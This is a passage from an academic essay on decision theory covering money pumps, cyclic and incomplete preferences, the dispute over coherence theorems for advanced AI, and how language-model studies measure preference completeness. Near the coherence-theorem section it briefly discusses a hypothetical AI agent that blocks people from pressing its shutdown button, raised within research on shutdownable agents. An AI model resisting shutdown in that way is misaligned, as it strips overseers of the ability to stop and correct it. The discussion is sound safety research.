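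A resolute agent also needs a way to choose from the whole set of options, and a cycle may not provide one, because for every option there is another that she prefers. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, calls a cycle *benign* if at least one option is worth choosing when all of them are available, and *vicious* if none is. One of his examples is a beautiful lawn that people can cross to save time. Each additional crossing does no visible damage, so one more always seems better, but no crossings would be better than the hundreds that ruin the grass. If people can see some moderate number of crossings as a reasonable total, the cycle is benign and they can resolve to stop there. If every total seems indefensible, the cycle is vicious and they have no plan to stick to.

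Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing from a cycle. One rule excludes an option only if another option beats it and everything it beats. In the professor's choice, this rule permits A, B and C but excludes A with a fee, because A without the fee beats it and everything it beats.

### Remembering past trades

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions the assumption that the agent forgets its earlier choices. A good memory can protect even a professor who never looks ahead. Suppose she accepts a swap only if she prefers the new contract to her current one and has never held anything she prefers to the new one. She swaps A for C. The dean then offers B, which she prefers to C, but she refuses because she once held A, which she prefers to B. She ends up with C, as she would through backward induction, but without predicting anything. No series of swaps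 can bring her back to A with less money, because she would then be worse off than when she started, and her rule forbids such a swap.

A weaker rule, which only forbids her to complete the loop, protects her less. She would swap A for C and C for B, then refuse to buy back A. She would avoid paying to end up where she started, but she would still have paid $40 to move from A to B, although she prefers A. Both rules also depend on a record of past trades, so they fail if an exploiter can approach the agent afresh each time, for example by opening a new conversation with a language model.

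Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, prove more generally that behaviour can violate every standard consistency assumption and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Such behaviour can also meet a requirement they call maximal opportunism, so the result does not rely on agents that avoid losses by passing up every gain. To recover the standard theory, they combine maximal opportunism with two further conditions. The three conditions together imply that the agent's choices follow an ordering and obey the sure-thing principle, which says that an option is better than another if it is at least as good however some uncertainty turns out, and better in at least one case.

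### Competition between exploiters

Even a forgetful, short-sighted professor cannot be exploited if nobody can make the whole series of offers. The dean can exploit her because he controls all three contracts. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) illustrates why such control matters with a buyer who wrongly thinks that eating an apple will save her life. She would pay $10 million for one, but competing sellers charge everyone the same price, so her mistake costs her nothing. If she thinks that only one farm's apples will save her, the farmer can charge her more.

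Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that, in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a sequence of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, even if her preferences change over time and she predicts her own behaviour badly. In an example from Laibson's slides, a consumer has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Each day she gives later days half the weight of the present, but she wrongly expects that tomorrow she will weight the two remaining days equally. A monopolist first offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units, which seems just as good to her. The next day he offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the two remaining days, which again seems just as good. She ends up with less on all three days, and he gains about a third of a unit. When traders compete, she instead moves to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then back to 3, 2 and 1, and loses nothing. A consumer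 who predicted her own behaviour correctly would be safe even from the monopolist.

The theorem is about preferences that shift over time, not a fixed cycle among contracts, so it does not prove that competition would protect the professor. Etchart, whom Gustafsson cites, suggested in 2002 that competition among exploiters would drive down their prices. Gustafsson replies that each exploiter would earn less but the victims would still lose their money. Who is right seems to depend on whether trading has costs. If trading is free, competition could push the fee to zero and the professor would trade around the cycle without losing money, but if each swap costs the exploiter something, she will have to cover that cost every time. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that, for the shifting preferences in their model, transaction costs make Dutch books plausible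 only when people mispredict their own behaviour.

An agent who cannot be exploited can still end up with a bad outcome. If Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, trading in a competitive market takes her to 3, 2 and 1. Her total is still 6, so nobody has taken anything from her, but she is worse off by her preferences on any of the three days.

### Pumps for agents with foresight

By the 1990s, many philosophers thought that foresight fully protected agents with cyclic preferences from exploitation. Rabinowicz had argued this himself, but in 1997 he found a money pump that works on an agent who uses backward induction. The pump has three rounds, and the exploiter has to repeat any refused offer in the next round.

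In the last round, she will accept whatever the dean offers, since he always offers something she prefers to what she has. Suppose she accepted C in the first round. In the second, accepting B would lead to A in the third, while refusing would lead to B. She prefers A to B even with the fees, so she would accept. Suppose instead that she refused C in the first round. In the second, accepting C would lead to B in the third, while refusing would lead to C, so she would accept and end up with B. In the first round, she is therefore choosing between finishing with A, after three fees, and finishing with B. She chooses A, so she pays three fees to end up with the contract she already had.

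This reasoning assumes that she trusts her future self even after a mistake. If backward induction is right, refusing the first offer is a mistake, and she might suspect that someone who has made one mistake will make another. She might likewise expect that accepting C would be a mistake, and that further mistakes would then leave her with C. If so, she should refuse, because refusing gets her B. This expectation is consistent with the setup of the pump.

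Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the *Upfront Money Pump* to avoid the problem. The professor starts with A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers. This time, the trading ends as soon as the professor accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A | A less $20 | The second offer, where she would take B | Accept |
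| 2. Swap A for B | B | The third offer, where she would take C | Accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At the third offer, she would swap A for C. At the second, she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, she is choosing between B and A with a $20 fee, so she takes A and pays the fee. She could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

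She needs to trust her later choices only if her earlier ones were rational. Suppose that refusing the first two offers were rational. She could then rely on herself to take C at the third, but she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would have been irrational after all. If refusing just the first offer were rational, she could rely on herself to take B at the second, but she prefers A with the fee to B. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational.

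The same trick can cost her a fortune if she always prefers the next contract in the cycle when it costs only a cent more, however much she would already be paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series until she pays $1,000,000.02 at the first offer. That takes about 100 million potential offers, one for each cent, so we learn more from the result about the structure of her preferences than about any danger she is likely to face.

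The upfront pump fails against the short-sighted professor, even though the original pump exploited her. She refuses to pay $20 for a contract she already has, refuses B because she prefers A, and then swaps A for C at no charge. The exploiter therefore has to know what kind of agent he is dealing with.

| Agent with the same cyclic preferences | Original pump, $20 per swap | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|
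| Judges each offer alone | A less $60 | C |
| Uses backward induction | C less $20 | A less $20 |
| Remembers every contract she has held | C less $20 | C |
| Resolves to keep A | A | A |
| Never trades | A | A |

Other money pumps are designed to work without backward induction. In Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The exploiter offers her three swaps: a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A, for which she pays a small fee. Each swap improves her holdings whatever she does about the other two, but all three together return her original bundle minus the fee. The pump works only if the goods come in interchangeable units and her preference for another unit doesn't depend on how many she already has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also object that one choice might affect how rationally she makes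 the next. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses a version without a sequence of choices and argues that it faces objections parallel to those against sequential pumps.

The worry about whether people can trust themselves after a mistake has also influenced arguments about other kinds of preference. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) construct a pump against people who care whether they know the odds of a bet. Their pump likewise doesn't require these people to expect that they will choose rationally after choosing irrationally.

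### Whether the escapes are themselves defects

Paying to avoid further offers often makes sense. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. The professor in the upfront pump, however, pays $20 to protect herself from her future self even though her preferences stay the same throughout. Gustafsson grants that the payment is rational given her preferences, and takes this to show that the preferences are at fault.

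Gustafsson objects that resolute choice requires people to act against their own preferences. To keep A in the upfront pump, the professor must refuse C at the third offer, even though she prefers C, no more offers will follow, and refusing gains her nothing. A defender might reply that adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she now wants to keep A, but then she has escaped by giving up the cycle, as the argument recommended. She might instead refuse C because she cares about keeping to her plans or about not being a victim. Gustafsson considers this irrational too, because it lets a past decision or a lost opportunity determine her choice when it no longer affects what she can get.

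The memory-based rule faces the same objection. When the professor refuses B because she once held A, she keeps C although she prefers B and A is no longer on offer. Any method that stops her partway round the loop must at some point have her refuse a swap she would accept if it were the only choice she ever faced. Unlike an agent who uses backward induction, one who relies on memory can justify this refusal only by what has already happened, not by what would happen next.

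Ahmed (2017), whom Gustafsson discusses, defends a compromise called *self-regulation*, under which an agent avoids, if possible, any option that might lead to a result she would never choose from the full set of results. Paying to keep A is such a result, so a self-regulating professor refuses the first offer in the upfront pump. Gustafsson responds with a pump that uses chance. The professor starts with a lottery ticket that gives her A, B or C with equal probability. After the draw, the dean will offer, for two fees, to replace A with C, B with A, or C with B, and she would accept. Before the draw, he offers to go away for one fee. If she refuses, she has the same chances of the same contracts but will pay two fees. Both results are worse than keeping the ticket without paying, so self-regulation cannot forbid either, and she pays the single fee.

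This pump also shows a gap in the defence based on memory. If the professor compares each contract only with contracts she has already held, she will refuse to pay before the draw and accept the swap after it. She will prefer her new contract to the one she drew, but over many such draws she gets A, B and C just as often as she would have without swapping, and she pays two fees every time. Her rule protects her when she trades contracts she has, but she needs a stricter one when she also holds lottery tickets.

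Ahmed also replies that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation in the upfront pump even if they are irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to his question, which is whether rationality forbids cycles. But it matters for whether cyclic preferences make an agent exploitable, because an agent that refuses swaps for a bad reason still keeps its money. Defenders of these pumps can accept this. Gustafsson claims that rational preferences should not force their owner into a foolish choice in any possible situation, because whether a person is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet. He doesn't claim that cyclic preferences usually have bad effects, or that anyone is likely to meet such an exploiter.

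Rabinowicz concludes that a persistent exploiter can money-pump an agent who has cyclic preferences and foresight, but he doubts that this alone shows the preferences to be irrational. He compares the case with violations of Reflection, the principle that your probabilities today should match the ones you expect to have tomorrow. Someone who expects to misjudge the odds tomorrow may violate Reflection, and a persistent bookmaker can exploit her, even though her expectation may be correct. Rabinowicz also doesn't endorse resolute choice as a requirement, because he thinks rationality applies to individual actions rather than to whole plans. In their joint article, he and Gustafsson leave open whether exploitability shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

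Cyclic preferences can still be exploited under some conditions. Suppose an agent has a fixed cycle and would pay a little to satisfy each of its preferences. It knows every offer in advance, uses backward induction, and at each step cares only about what it can still get. An exploiter who can commit to the upfront series of offers will then get a fee from it. If the agent instead judges each offer alone and keeps no record, the original money pump is enough. A test that finds only cyclic choices does not establish which of these conditions hold, so it cannot show that the agent would lose money.

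An agent can also miss a gain without suffering a sure loss. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a problem in which backward induction leads an agent with cyclic preferences to defeat its own purposes. The agent takes A at the first opportunity, although by waiting it could have had A with some extra money. It doesn't wait because it expects that it would then settle for B at the next step, and it prefers A to B. Nobody has taken anything from the agent, so a measure that counts only exploitation would not count this failure.

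### Preferences that are acyclic but not transitive

Suppose the professor still prefers A to B and B to C but now has no preference between A and C. Like the coffee drinker's, her preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle, so an argument that rules out only cycles does not by itself establish transitivity. The upfront pump no longer works because, at the third offer, she has no reason to prefer C to A and might keep A. She therefore need not take B at the second offer or pay at the first.

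If she is indifferent between A and C, a small bonus can complete the cycle. She starts with C, then pays $20 for B and another $20 for A. The dean then offers her C plus $1, which she should prefer to A if she is truly indifferent between the two contracts. She ends up with C again, $39 poorer. This version works only if she is short-sighted, but adding a small fee to A produces a cycle that the upfront pump can also exploit. She prefers B to C, C to A with the fee, and A with the fee to B.

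The weak point is the step from indifference between C and A to a preference for C over A when A comes with a fee. Gustafsson concedes that this step is a special case of transitivity, so anyone who doubts transitivity may doubt it too. A traveller might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar.

Gustafsson therefore offers a second argument, which uses lottery tickets instead of fees to create the cycle. Imagine three tickets whose prizes depend on the colour of a ball:

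| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Ticket 1 is better than ticket 2 if the ball is red or white, and just as good if it is blue. Ticket 2 is better than ticket 3 if the ball is red or blue, and just as good if it is white. Ticket 3 is better than ticket 1 if the ball is white or blue, and just as good if it is red. If the professor prefers one ticket to another whenever it is never worse and sometimes better, she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. These preferences form a cycle, so the upfront pump applies to the tickets.

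The professor could reject that principle. If the three colours are equally likely, all three tickets give her the same chances of the same contracts, so someone who cares only about those chances will be indifferent between them. For people with transitive preferences, judging the tickets by their chances never conflicts in this way with judging them by the principle. The professor must give up one of these two ways of judging, but it is not obvious which.

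Both arguments also assume that an agent with no preference between A and C is indifferent between them. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between them, adding a dollar to one option need not make the agent prefer it, and ticket 1 is not at least as good as ticket 2 when the ball is blue. Gustafsson's case for transitivity therefore depends on a separate money pump against preferential gaps.

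## Incomplete preferences, and how they come to look like other failures

A tenant scores flats for quiet and for light, and counts one flat as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both. Flat A gets 3 for quiet and 1 for light, written (3, 1). Flat A-plus is identical except for its better windows, and scores (4, 2). Flat B is above a bar but faces south, and scores (1, 5). She prefers A-plus to A. B is noisier but brighter than both, so she has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

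Her preferences are transitive, because if X scores at least as high as Y on both scales, and Y at least as high as Z, then X scores at least as high as Z on both. They are incomplete because neither A nor B is at least as good as the other. If she were indifferent between A and B, the better windows would make her prefer A-plus to B, but she doesn't. By contrast, the professor with cyclic preferences ranks every pair of contracts but violates transitivity.

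Economists have built theories around both kinds of agent. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a paper on choice under uncertainty, describes one tradition that gives up completeness and keeps transitivity, and another that does the reverse. A theory that gave up both would be coherent in principle, but nobody has yet tested one against data.

### Recording a gap as indifference

Suppose a researcher shows the tenant two flats at a time and lets her answer "the first", "the second" or "no preference". She answers honestly, and the researcher records "no preference" as indifference. In the data, she then appears indifferent between A-plus and B, and between B and A. Transitivity would require her to be indifferent between A-plus and A as well, but she prefers A-plus, so the researcher wrongly reports that her preferences are intransitive.

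The error in effect replaces her rule with another. She counts one flat as at least as good as another only when it does at least as well on both scales. In the data, a flat counts as at least as good unless she prefers the other, so doing better on either scale is enough. This second rule is always complete and often intransitive. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) discusses two theories that differ in the same way. Bewley preferences require an option to look at least as good on every probability estimate the agent takes seriously, so they are transitive but can be incomplete. Justifiable preferences require this on only one estimate, so they are complete but can be intransitive.

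Counting cycles would not expose the mistake, because the data contain only one strict preference. The same three answers could also come from someone like the coffee drinker, who cannot detect small differences and whose preferences really do violate transitivity. Adding a flat that scores (5, 3) distinguishes the tenant from the coffee drinker. The tenant prefers it to A-plus, and A-plus to A, but has no preference between B and any of the three. The coffee drinker could not answer this way about cups of coffee, because if she can taste each of two steps, the first and last cups are more than two just-noticeable differences apart, and no other cup can be within one such difference of both.

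The error can also make the tenant look exploitable. Someone who really was indifferent would trade A-plus for B and a dollar, then trade B for A and another dollar, giving up the better windows for $2. The tenant need not accept either offer, because she cannot compare B with A-plus or A, and an extra dollar doesn't change that.

### What a forced choice does to a gap

Many experiments don't allow "no preference" as an answer. When the tenant has no preference, she still has to pick a flat, and the results depend on how she picks.

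| How she picks when B is one of the two flats | What the researcher sees | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin every time | The same answer twice only half the time | Poor repeatability |
| Takes the flat listed first | A different answer when the order changes | A failure of invariance |
| Takes the quieter flat | The ranking A-plus, A, B | Completeness |
| Tosses a coin once for each pair and sticks to the result | A fixed cycle one time in four, otherwise a ranking | Intransitivity or completeness |

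The cycle appears when the coins favour A over B and B over A-plus, because she already prefers A-plus to A.

Tossing a new coin every time also complicates tests of transitivity. She picks A over B half the time and B over A-plus half the time, but never A over A-plus, so she violates weak stochastic transitivity. Yet her choices fit a mixture model, because she could be following the order for quiet (A-plus, A, B) half the time and the order for light (B, A-plus, A) the other half. More data don't help, because with any odd number of repetitions her majority choices form a cycle a quarter of the time, whereas the colleague's apparent cycles disappear as the repetitions increase. If she replaces the coin with a rule of taking the flat listed first, pooling the data from both listing orders gives the same choice probabilities.

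Her choice might also depend on the other options on the menu. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, uses incomplete preferences to explain the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly inferior version of it is added. If the tenant favours flats that are better than another on the list, adding A to a choice between A-plus and B will lead her to choose A-plus. This resembles the failure that Buchanan and Foster found when they added an inferior third portfolio.

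Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that forcing people to choose between incomparable options often makes them look intransitive. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022). In two experiments, they showed people every possible menu of two or more headsets from a set of five. Some participants had to choose each time, while others could put off the choice at a small cost. Among the 282 participants whose data they analysed, 57 percent of those forced to choose were entirely consistent, against 71 percent of those who could defer. The difference came mainly from people whose questionnaire answers marked them as indecisive. In this group, 47 percent of those forced to choose were consistent, against 78 percent of those who could defer. For decisive people, the figures were 70 and 72 percent.

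Part of the overall difference is automatic, because people can't contradict themselves on menus where they make no choice. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have been consistent on the same menus. The correction reduces the difference from 14 percentage points to about 4. Another experiment, with lotteries, found no significant overall difference between the groups. Incomplete preferences probably explain some of the inconsistency in forced choices, especially among indecisive people, but 29 percent of those who were free to defer still contradicted themselves.

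Another approach is to let people choose several options at once. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, offered 138 people 50 menus of gift-card pairs. Anyone who selected everything on a menu could end up with a random item from it, so people with a favourite had a reason not to select everything. Participants selected both options on 16 percent of the two-option menus. The choices of 100 participants came close to fitting a ranking, and the best-fitting ranking included at least one tie for 83 percent of them.

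This method reveals indifference that a single forced choice would hide, but its interpretation assumes complete preferences. If the tenant selected both flats in a pair whenever she had a preferential gap between them, no ranking would fit all her answers, and an analyst would count at least one answer as a mistake.

The same problem affects the training of AI systems on human preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who supply the data generally have to pick one of two alternatives and cannot say that they are unable to compare them. It argues that this requirement can make a fully rational person appear only partly rational.

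### A money pump for gaps

In 1997, Ruth Chang suggested a simple money pump against gaps. The tenant lives in A-plus, and the landlord offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A-plus to B, so she may accept. He then offers to swap B for A, and she may accept again. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up in A, which is worse than A-plus on both scales.

The professor's preferences required her to accept each swap, but the tenant's only permit it. If the tenant tosses a coin at each offer, she ends up in A a quarter of the time, but she never does if she always keeps her current flat. So whether a gap in her preferences leaves her worse off depends on how she chooses between options she doesn't rank.

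In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that such an agent never choose an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. The tenant can swap A-plus for B, but must then refuse A. The professor needed a similar memory to protect herself, and it sometimes made her refuse a contract she preferred to the one she had. The tenant's refusal doesn't go against any preference, because the tenant doesn't prefer A to B.

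The policy does not tell her to choose a worse option over a better one, though it could seem to. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which is worse than Y. The policy forbids Y, but it also forbids Z, because by transitivity Z is worse than X too. Turning down X left her only with options worse than X, so she would not have turned it down if she had known what was coming.

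Now suppose she gives up A-plus for a lottery ticket that might win her a mansion, and the ticket loses. If she must then choose between A and having nowhere to live, the policy forbids both, although she should obviously take A. A workable rule has to compare whole plans, including their risks.

A rule should also stop her from missing gains. If she starts in A and can swap it for B and then B for A-plus, she will never get A-plus if she only accepts swaps to flats she prefers. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first ranks anchovy above both and the second ranks it below both. The second vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and the first vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom if they can only reach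 pepperoni through anchovy.

Thornley replied with the *Caprice Rule*. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something at least as good on every scale and better on at least one, then picks freely from the rest. In Chang's pump, this rules out ending up in A, because the tenant could have stayed in A-plus. In the reverse case, it rules out staying in A, because she could get A-plus.

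*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) distinguishes two kinds of protection. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if, in addition, it never accepts a sure loss by choice or passes up a sure gain. Petersen assumes only Suzumura consistency, which means that no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons returns to its start with a strict preference along the way. The tenant's preferences meet this condition, but the miscoded record of them does not. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) argues that rationality requires Suzumura consistency but neither completeness nor transitivity.

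Petersen proves that even a short-sighted agent with such preferences is unexploitable when there is no uncertainty. To make the agent opportunistic as well, Petersen adds a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent chooses among the plans it now finds acceptable and avoids any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Backward induction with this rule makes the agent opportunistic even under uncertainty. Backward induction does not guarantee this without the comparison at earlier points.

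### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley proposed his policy as part of an attack on an argument about advanced AI, which runs as follows:

1. Theorems show that an agent risks choosing a *dominated strategy* unless it can be described as maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a single score. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
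2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to describe sufficiently advanced agents as maximising expected utility.

Thornley rejects the first premise, arguing that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that preferences fit an expected-utility description if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. It isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorems are, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions about how agents choose, and Thornley's policy violates one of them.

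Several critics thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that he was bound to find none. They use the term for any result showing that an agent must have some orderly property to avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Thornley answered that the label doesn't matter. If the theorem is about expected utility and dominated strategies, he argued, the argument's premise is false, and if it is about something weaker, the conclusion does not follow. He seems to be right about this, but his answer does not refute critics who expect advanced agents to maximise expected utility for other reasons, such as the simplicity of that design.

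Others defended completeness itself. One critic found it hard to imagine a highly capable and useful system without complete preferences, and another replied that people have gaps in their preferences and are still generally intelligent. Economists have long doubted the axiom. Petersen's article *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom* cites Robert Aumann's influential claim that completeness is neither an accurate description of people nor a compelling requirement of rationality.

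A more practical objection is that agents seldom know which offers are coming. Wentworth argued that when an agent considers swapping mushroom for anchovy, it may not know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni, even if it plans ahead. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the swap as a lottery over what might happen next and apply the Caprice Rule to lotteries. If the agent doesn't foresee an opportunity at all, it may miss a gain, but it won't know it and so has no reason to change its preferences. This answers the claim that agents would complete their own preferences, but a far-sighted designer or a training process could still complete them. Thornley accepted this and replied that designers could also choose to keep the preferences incomplete.

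The deepest disagreement is over whether an agent that follows these rules still has gaps in its preferences in any useful sense. Suppose a coin toss will give the tenant either A, with an option to swap it for B, or B, with an option to swap it for A-plus. She makes a plan before the toss and judges it by its average score on each scale.

| Plan | Where she could end up | Average score | Complete ranking that it fits |
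|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in both cases | B or A-plus | (2.5, 3.5) | A-plus, B, A |
| Always end up in B | B | (1, 5) | B, A-plus, A |
| Always avoid B | A or A-plus | (3.5, 1.5) | A-plus, A, B |
| Never swap | A or B | (2, 3) | None |

Swapping in both cases is better on both scales than never swapping, so the Caprice Rule forbids never swapping. Each of the three remaining plans is what someone with a complete ranking would do, and together the plans fit all three strict rankings that put A-plus above A. Once she has chosen a plan, she behaves as if her preferences were complete, as the critics say. But she had no preference among the three plans beforehand, and may choose a different one next time.

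Wentworth and Petersen disagree about which of these facts matters. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they do not resist being shut down early. Wentworth worried that an agent might arbitrarily choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen replied that the missing preferences are meant to keep the agent from wanting to make one length more likely than another, and that other parts of Thornley's proposal govern how the agent then acts.

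Petersen also proves limits on how far an agent can come to act as if its preferences were complete. If no unforeseen options appear, the agent's choices between the options it initially found acceptable stay arbitrary. If new options appear, the agent may have to favour one of two options that it cannot compare. But if the options fall into groups such that the agent can compare any two within a group and none across groups, at least as many options stay open as there are groups. For the tenant, A and A-plus form one group and B another, so at least two options stay open.

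These rules make her choices depend on her history. Suppose there is also a flat B-plus, which scores (2, 6). She must refuse to swap B for A if she gave up A-plus for B, and refuse to swap A for B if she gave up B-plus for A. A researcher who asks her to choose between A and B would get opposite answers in the two cases and might report a failure of persistence, although her preferences never changed. Gustafsson's objection to the professor's use of memory, that lost opportunities should not affect a choice, has less force here. The tenant's preferences don't settle the choice, so deciding by history is no worse than tossing a coin. She does need a reliable memory to follow the rules, however, and a landlord who could erase it could still move her from A-plus to A.

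### What studies of language models measure as completeness

The completeness score that Buchanan and Foster use, which checks whether a model's answer is on the menu, would be perfect for any model if the experimenter blocked every other answer, whatever the model's preferences were. Mazeika and colleagues, who use decisiveness instead, say that a decisive model's preferences might still be random arrangements. Neither measure tracks the axiom:

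| Agent | Complete preferences? | Stays on the menu? | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant who always takes the quieter flat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tenant who answers "I can't compare them" | No | No | No |
| Person who is indifferent between all flats and tosses a coin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person who ranks all flats but answers in her own words | Yes | No | Yes |

Some studies let models decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with four possible answers: one action, the other, "Equal", or "Depends", which included being unable to decide. This separates indifference from other reasons for not choosing, although a model might also answer "Depends" because the dilemma gives too little information. The paper leaves both neutral answers out of its rankings, which avoids the coding error, and reports neutrality separately. A single neutrality rate would not show how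 many of those answers came from incomplete preferences.

Forced choice doesn't seem to create most of the preferences that researchers find in models. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested which sources 13 models trusted when documents disagreed. When the researchers added the answer "Can't be answered", every model's ranking of the sources remained transitive, and 11 kept the same ranking. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that adding a neutral answer rarely changed the measured preferences by more than five percentage points.

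But models may fail to use a neutral answer even when it is correct. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to work out what followed from a given set of preferences. When those preferences left the bundles in a question unranked, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they got every matched question with a definite answer right. The test concerned preferences in the prompt rather than the models' own, but it suggests that a model's failure to report gaps in its preferences is weak evidence that it has none. The order of the options can also affect how often a model gives a neutral answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that a model chose "unknown" 92.6 percent of the time when it was the first option and about 95.3 percent of the time when it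 came later.

Researchers could instead look for gaps by improving one of the options. Suppose a model picks A-plus, an improved version of A, over A 99 percent of the time and is evenly split between A and B. If each option has a single score and the difference determines the odds, the model should also pick A-plus over B 99 percent of the time. If it stays near 50 percent, its preferences may have a gap, or its choices may just be noisier when the options are unlike. Larger improvements would help tell these apart. A model with a noisy but complete ranking should eventually favour the improved flat as it gets quieter, but the tenant never will, because no amount of quiet makes up for the missing light.

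## Choices that are stable over time but depend on wording, and the reverse

A doctor recommends one of three treatments for lung cancer. Out of every hundred patients, the results are as follows:

| Treatment | Survive treatment | Alive after five years | Die during treatment | Dead within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 34 | 10 | 66 |
| Combined | 95 | 28 | 5 | 72 |
| Radiation | 100 | 22 | 0 | 78 |

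If the hospital sends her only the survival figures, she looks for the most long-term survivors and ranks surgery first, the combined treatment second and radiation last. If it sends her only the deaths, the deaths during treatment alarm her and she ranks the treatments in the reverse order. Both rankings are complete and transitive, and she will give the same answers next year. But she violates invariance, because 90 survivors out of a hundred and 10 deaths out of a hundred are the same fact.

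Her assistant has the opposite fault. He converts all the figures into deaths before comparing the treatments, so the format never affects him. This month he ranks the treatments by deaths within five years, but next month he will rank them by deaths during treatment, although he will have learned nothing new. On any given day his answers are transitive, repeatable and invariant, but they are not persistent. So neither persistence nor invariance implies the other.

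The combined treatment is invented, but the other figures come from a 1982 experiment that Tversky and Kahneman (1986) describe in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. Of the 217 people who saw survival figures, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent of the 336 who saw deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Each person saw only one format, so the experiment could not show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least a quarter of people would have chosen differently if shown the other format.

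If the hospital uses each format half the time, then when the doctor chooses between any two treatments, she picks each one half the time. Someone who sees her choices but not the hospital's figures could easily conclude that she is indifferent and tosses a coin. When she is offered all three treatments at once, however, she picks surgery or radiation and never the combined treatment, which an indifferent person would sometimes pick.

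Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe an agent with the same structure, who picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. They point out that no transitive preference relation can explain such choices. If the doctor never picks the combined treatment from all three, she must prefer one of the others to it, but her choices between pairs show no such preference. Her choices do, however, fit a mixture of rankings, as the adviser's choices of meeting place do.

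### When two descriptions name the same option

Tversky and Kahneman regard invariance as one of the most basic principles of rational choice. Theorists trying to accommodate people's actual behaviour had given up other principles, including transitivity, but had generally kept this one. They mostly left it unstated, since a theory that describes gambles by their probabilities and payoffs already assumes that nothing else about the description matters.

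To decide whether two descriptions present the same problem, Tversky and Kahneman appeal to what the decision maker would say on reflection. One of their experiments is a clear case. They asked 150 people to make two choices, knowing that both would count:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000

Most people took the sure gain and most took the risky loss, with 73 percent choosing both. Combined, these choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options combine to give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether one wins or loses. Only 3 percent chose that pair, but everyone chose it when the researchers presented the gambles already combined. People were very surprised to learn that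 they had chosen the worse pair, so they had failed by their own standard.

Salant and Rubinstein let whoever is modelling the choice decide what counts as a *frame*, which they define as observable information that affects a choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and the option that an online shop selects by default. They also warn against calling everything a frame. A matchmaker who recommends one man for one woman and a different man for another isn't showing a framing effect, because each match is a different outcome.

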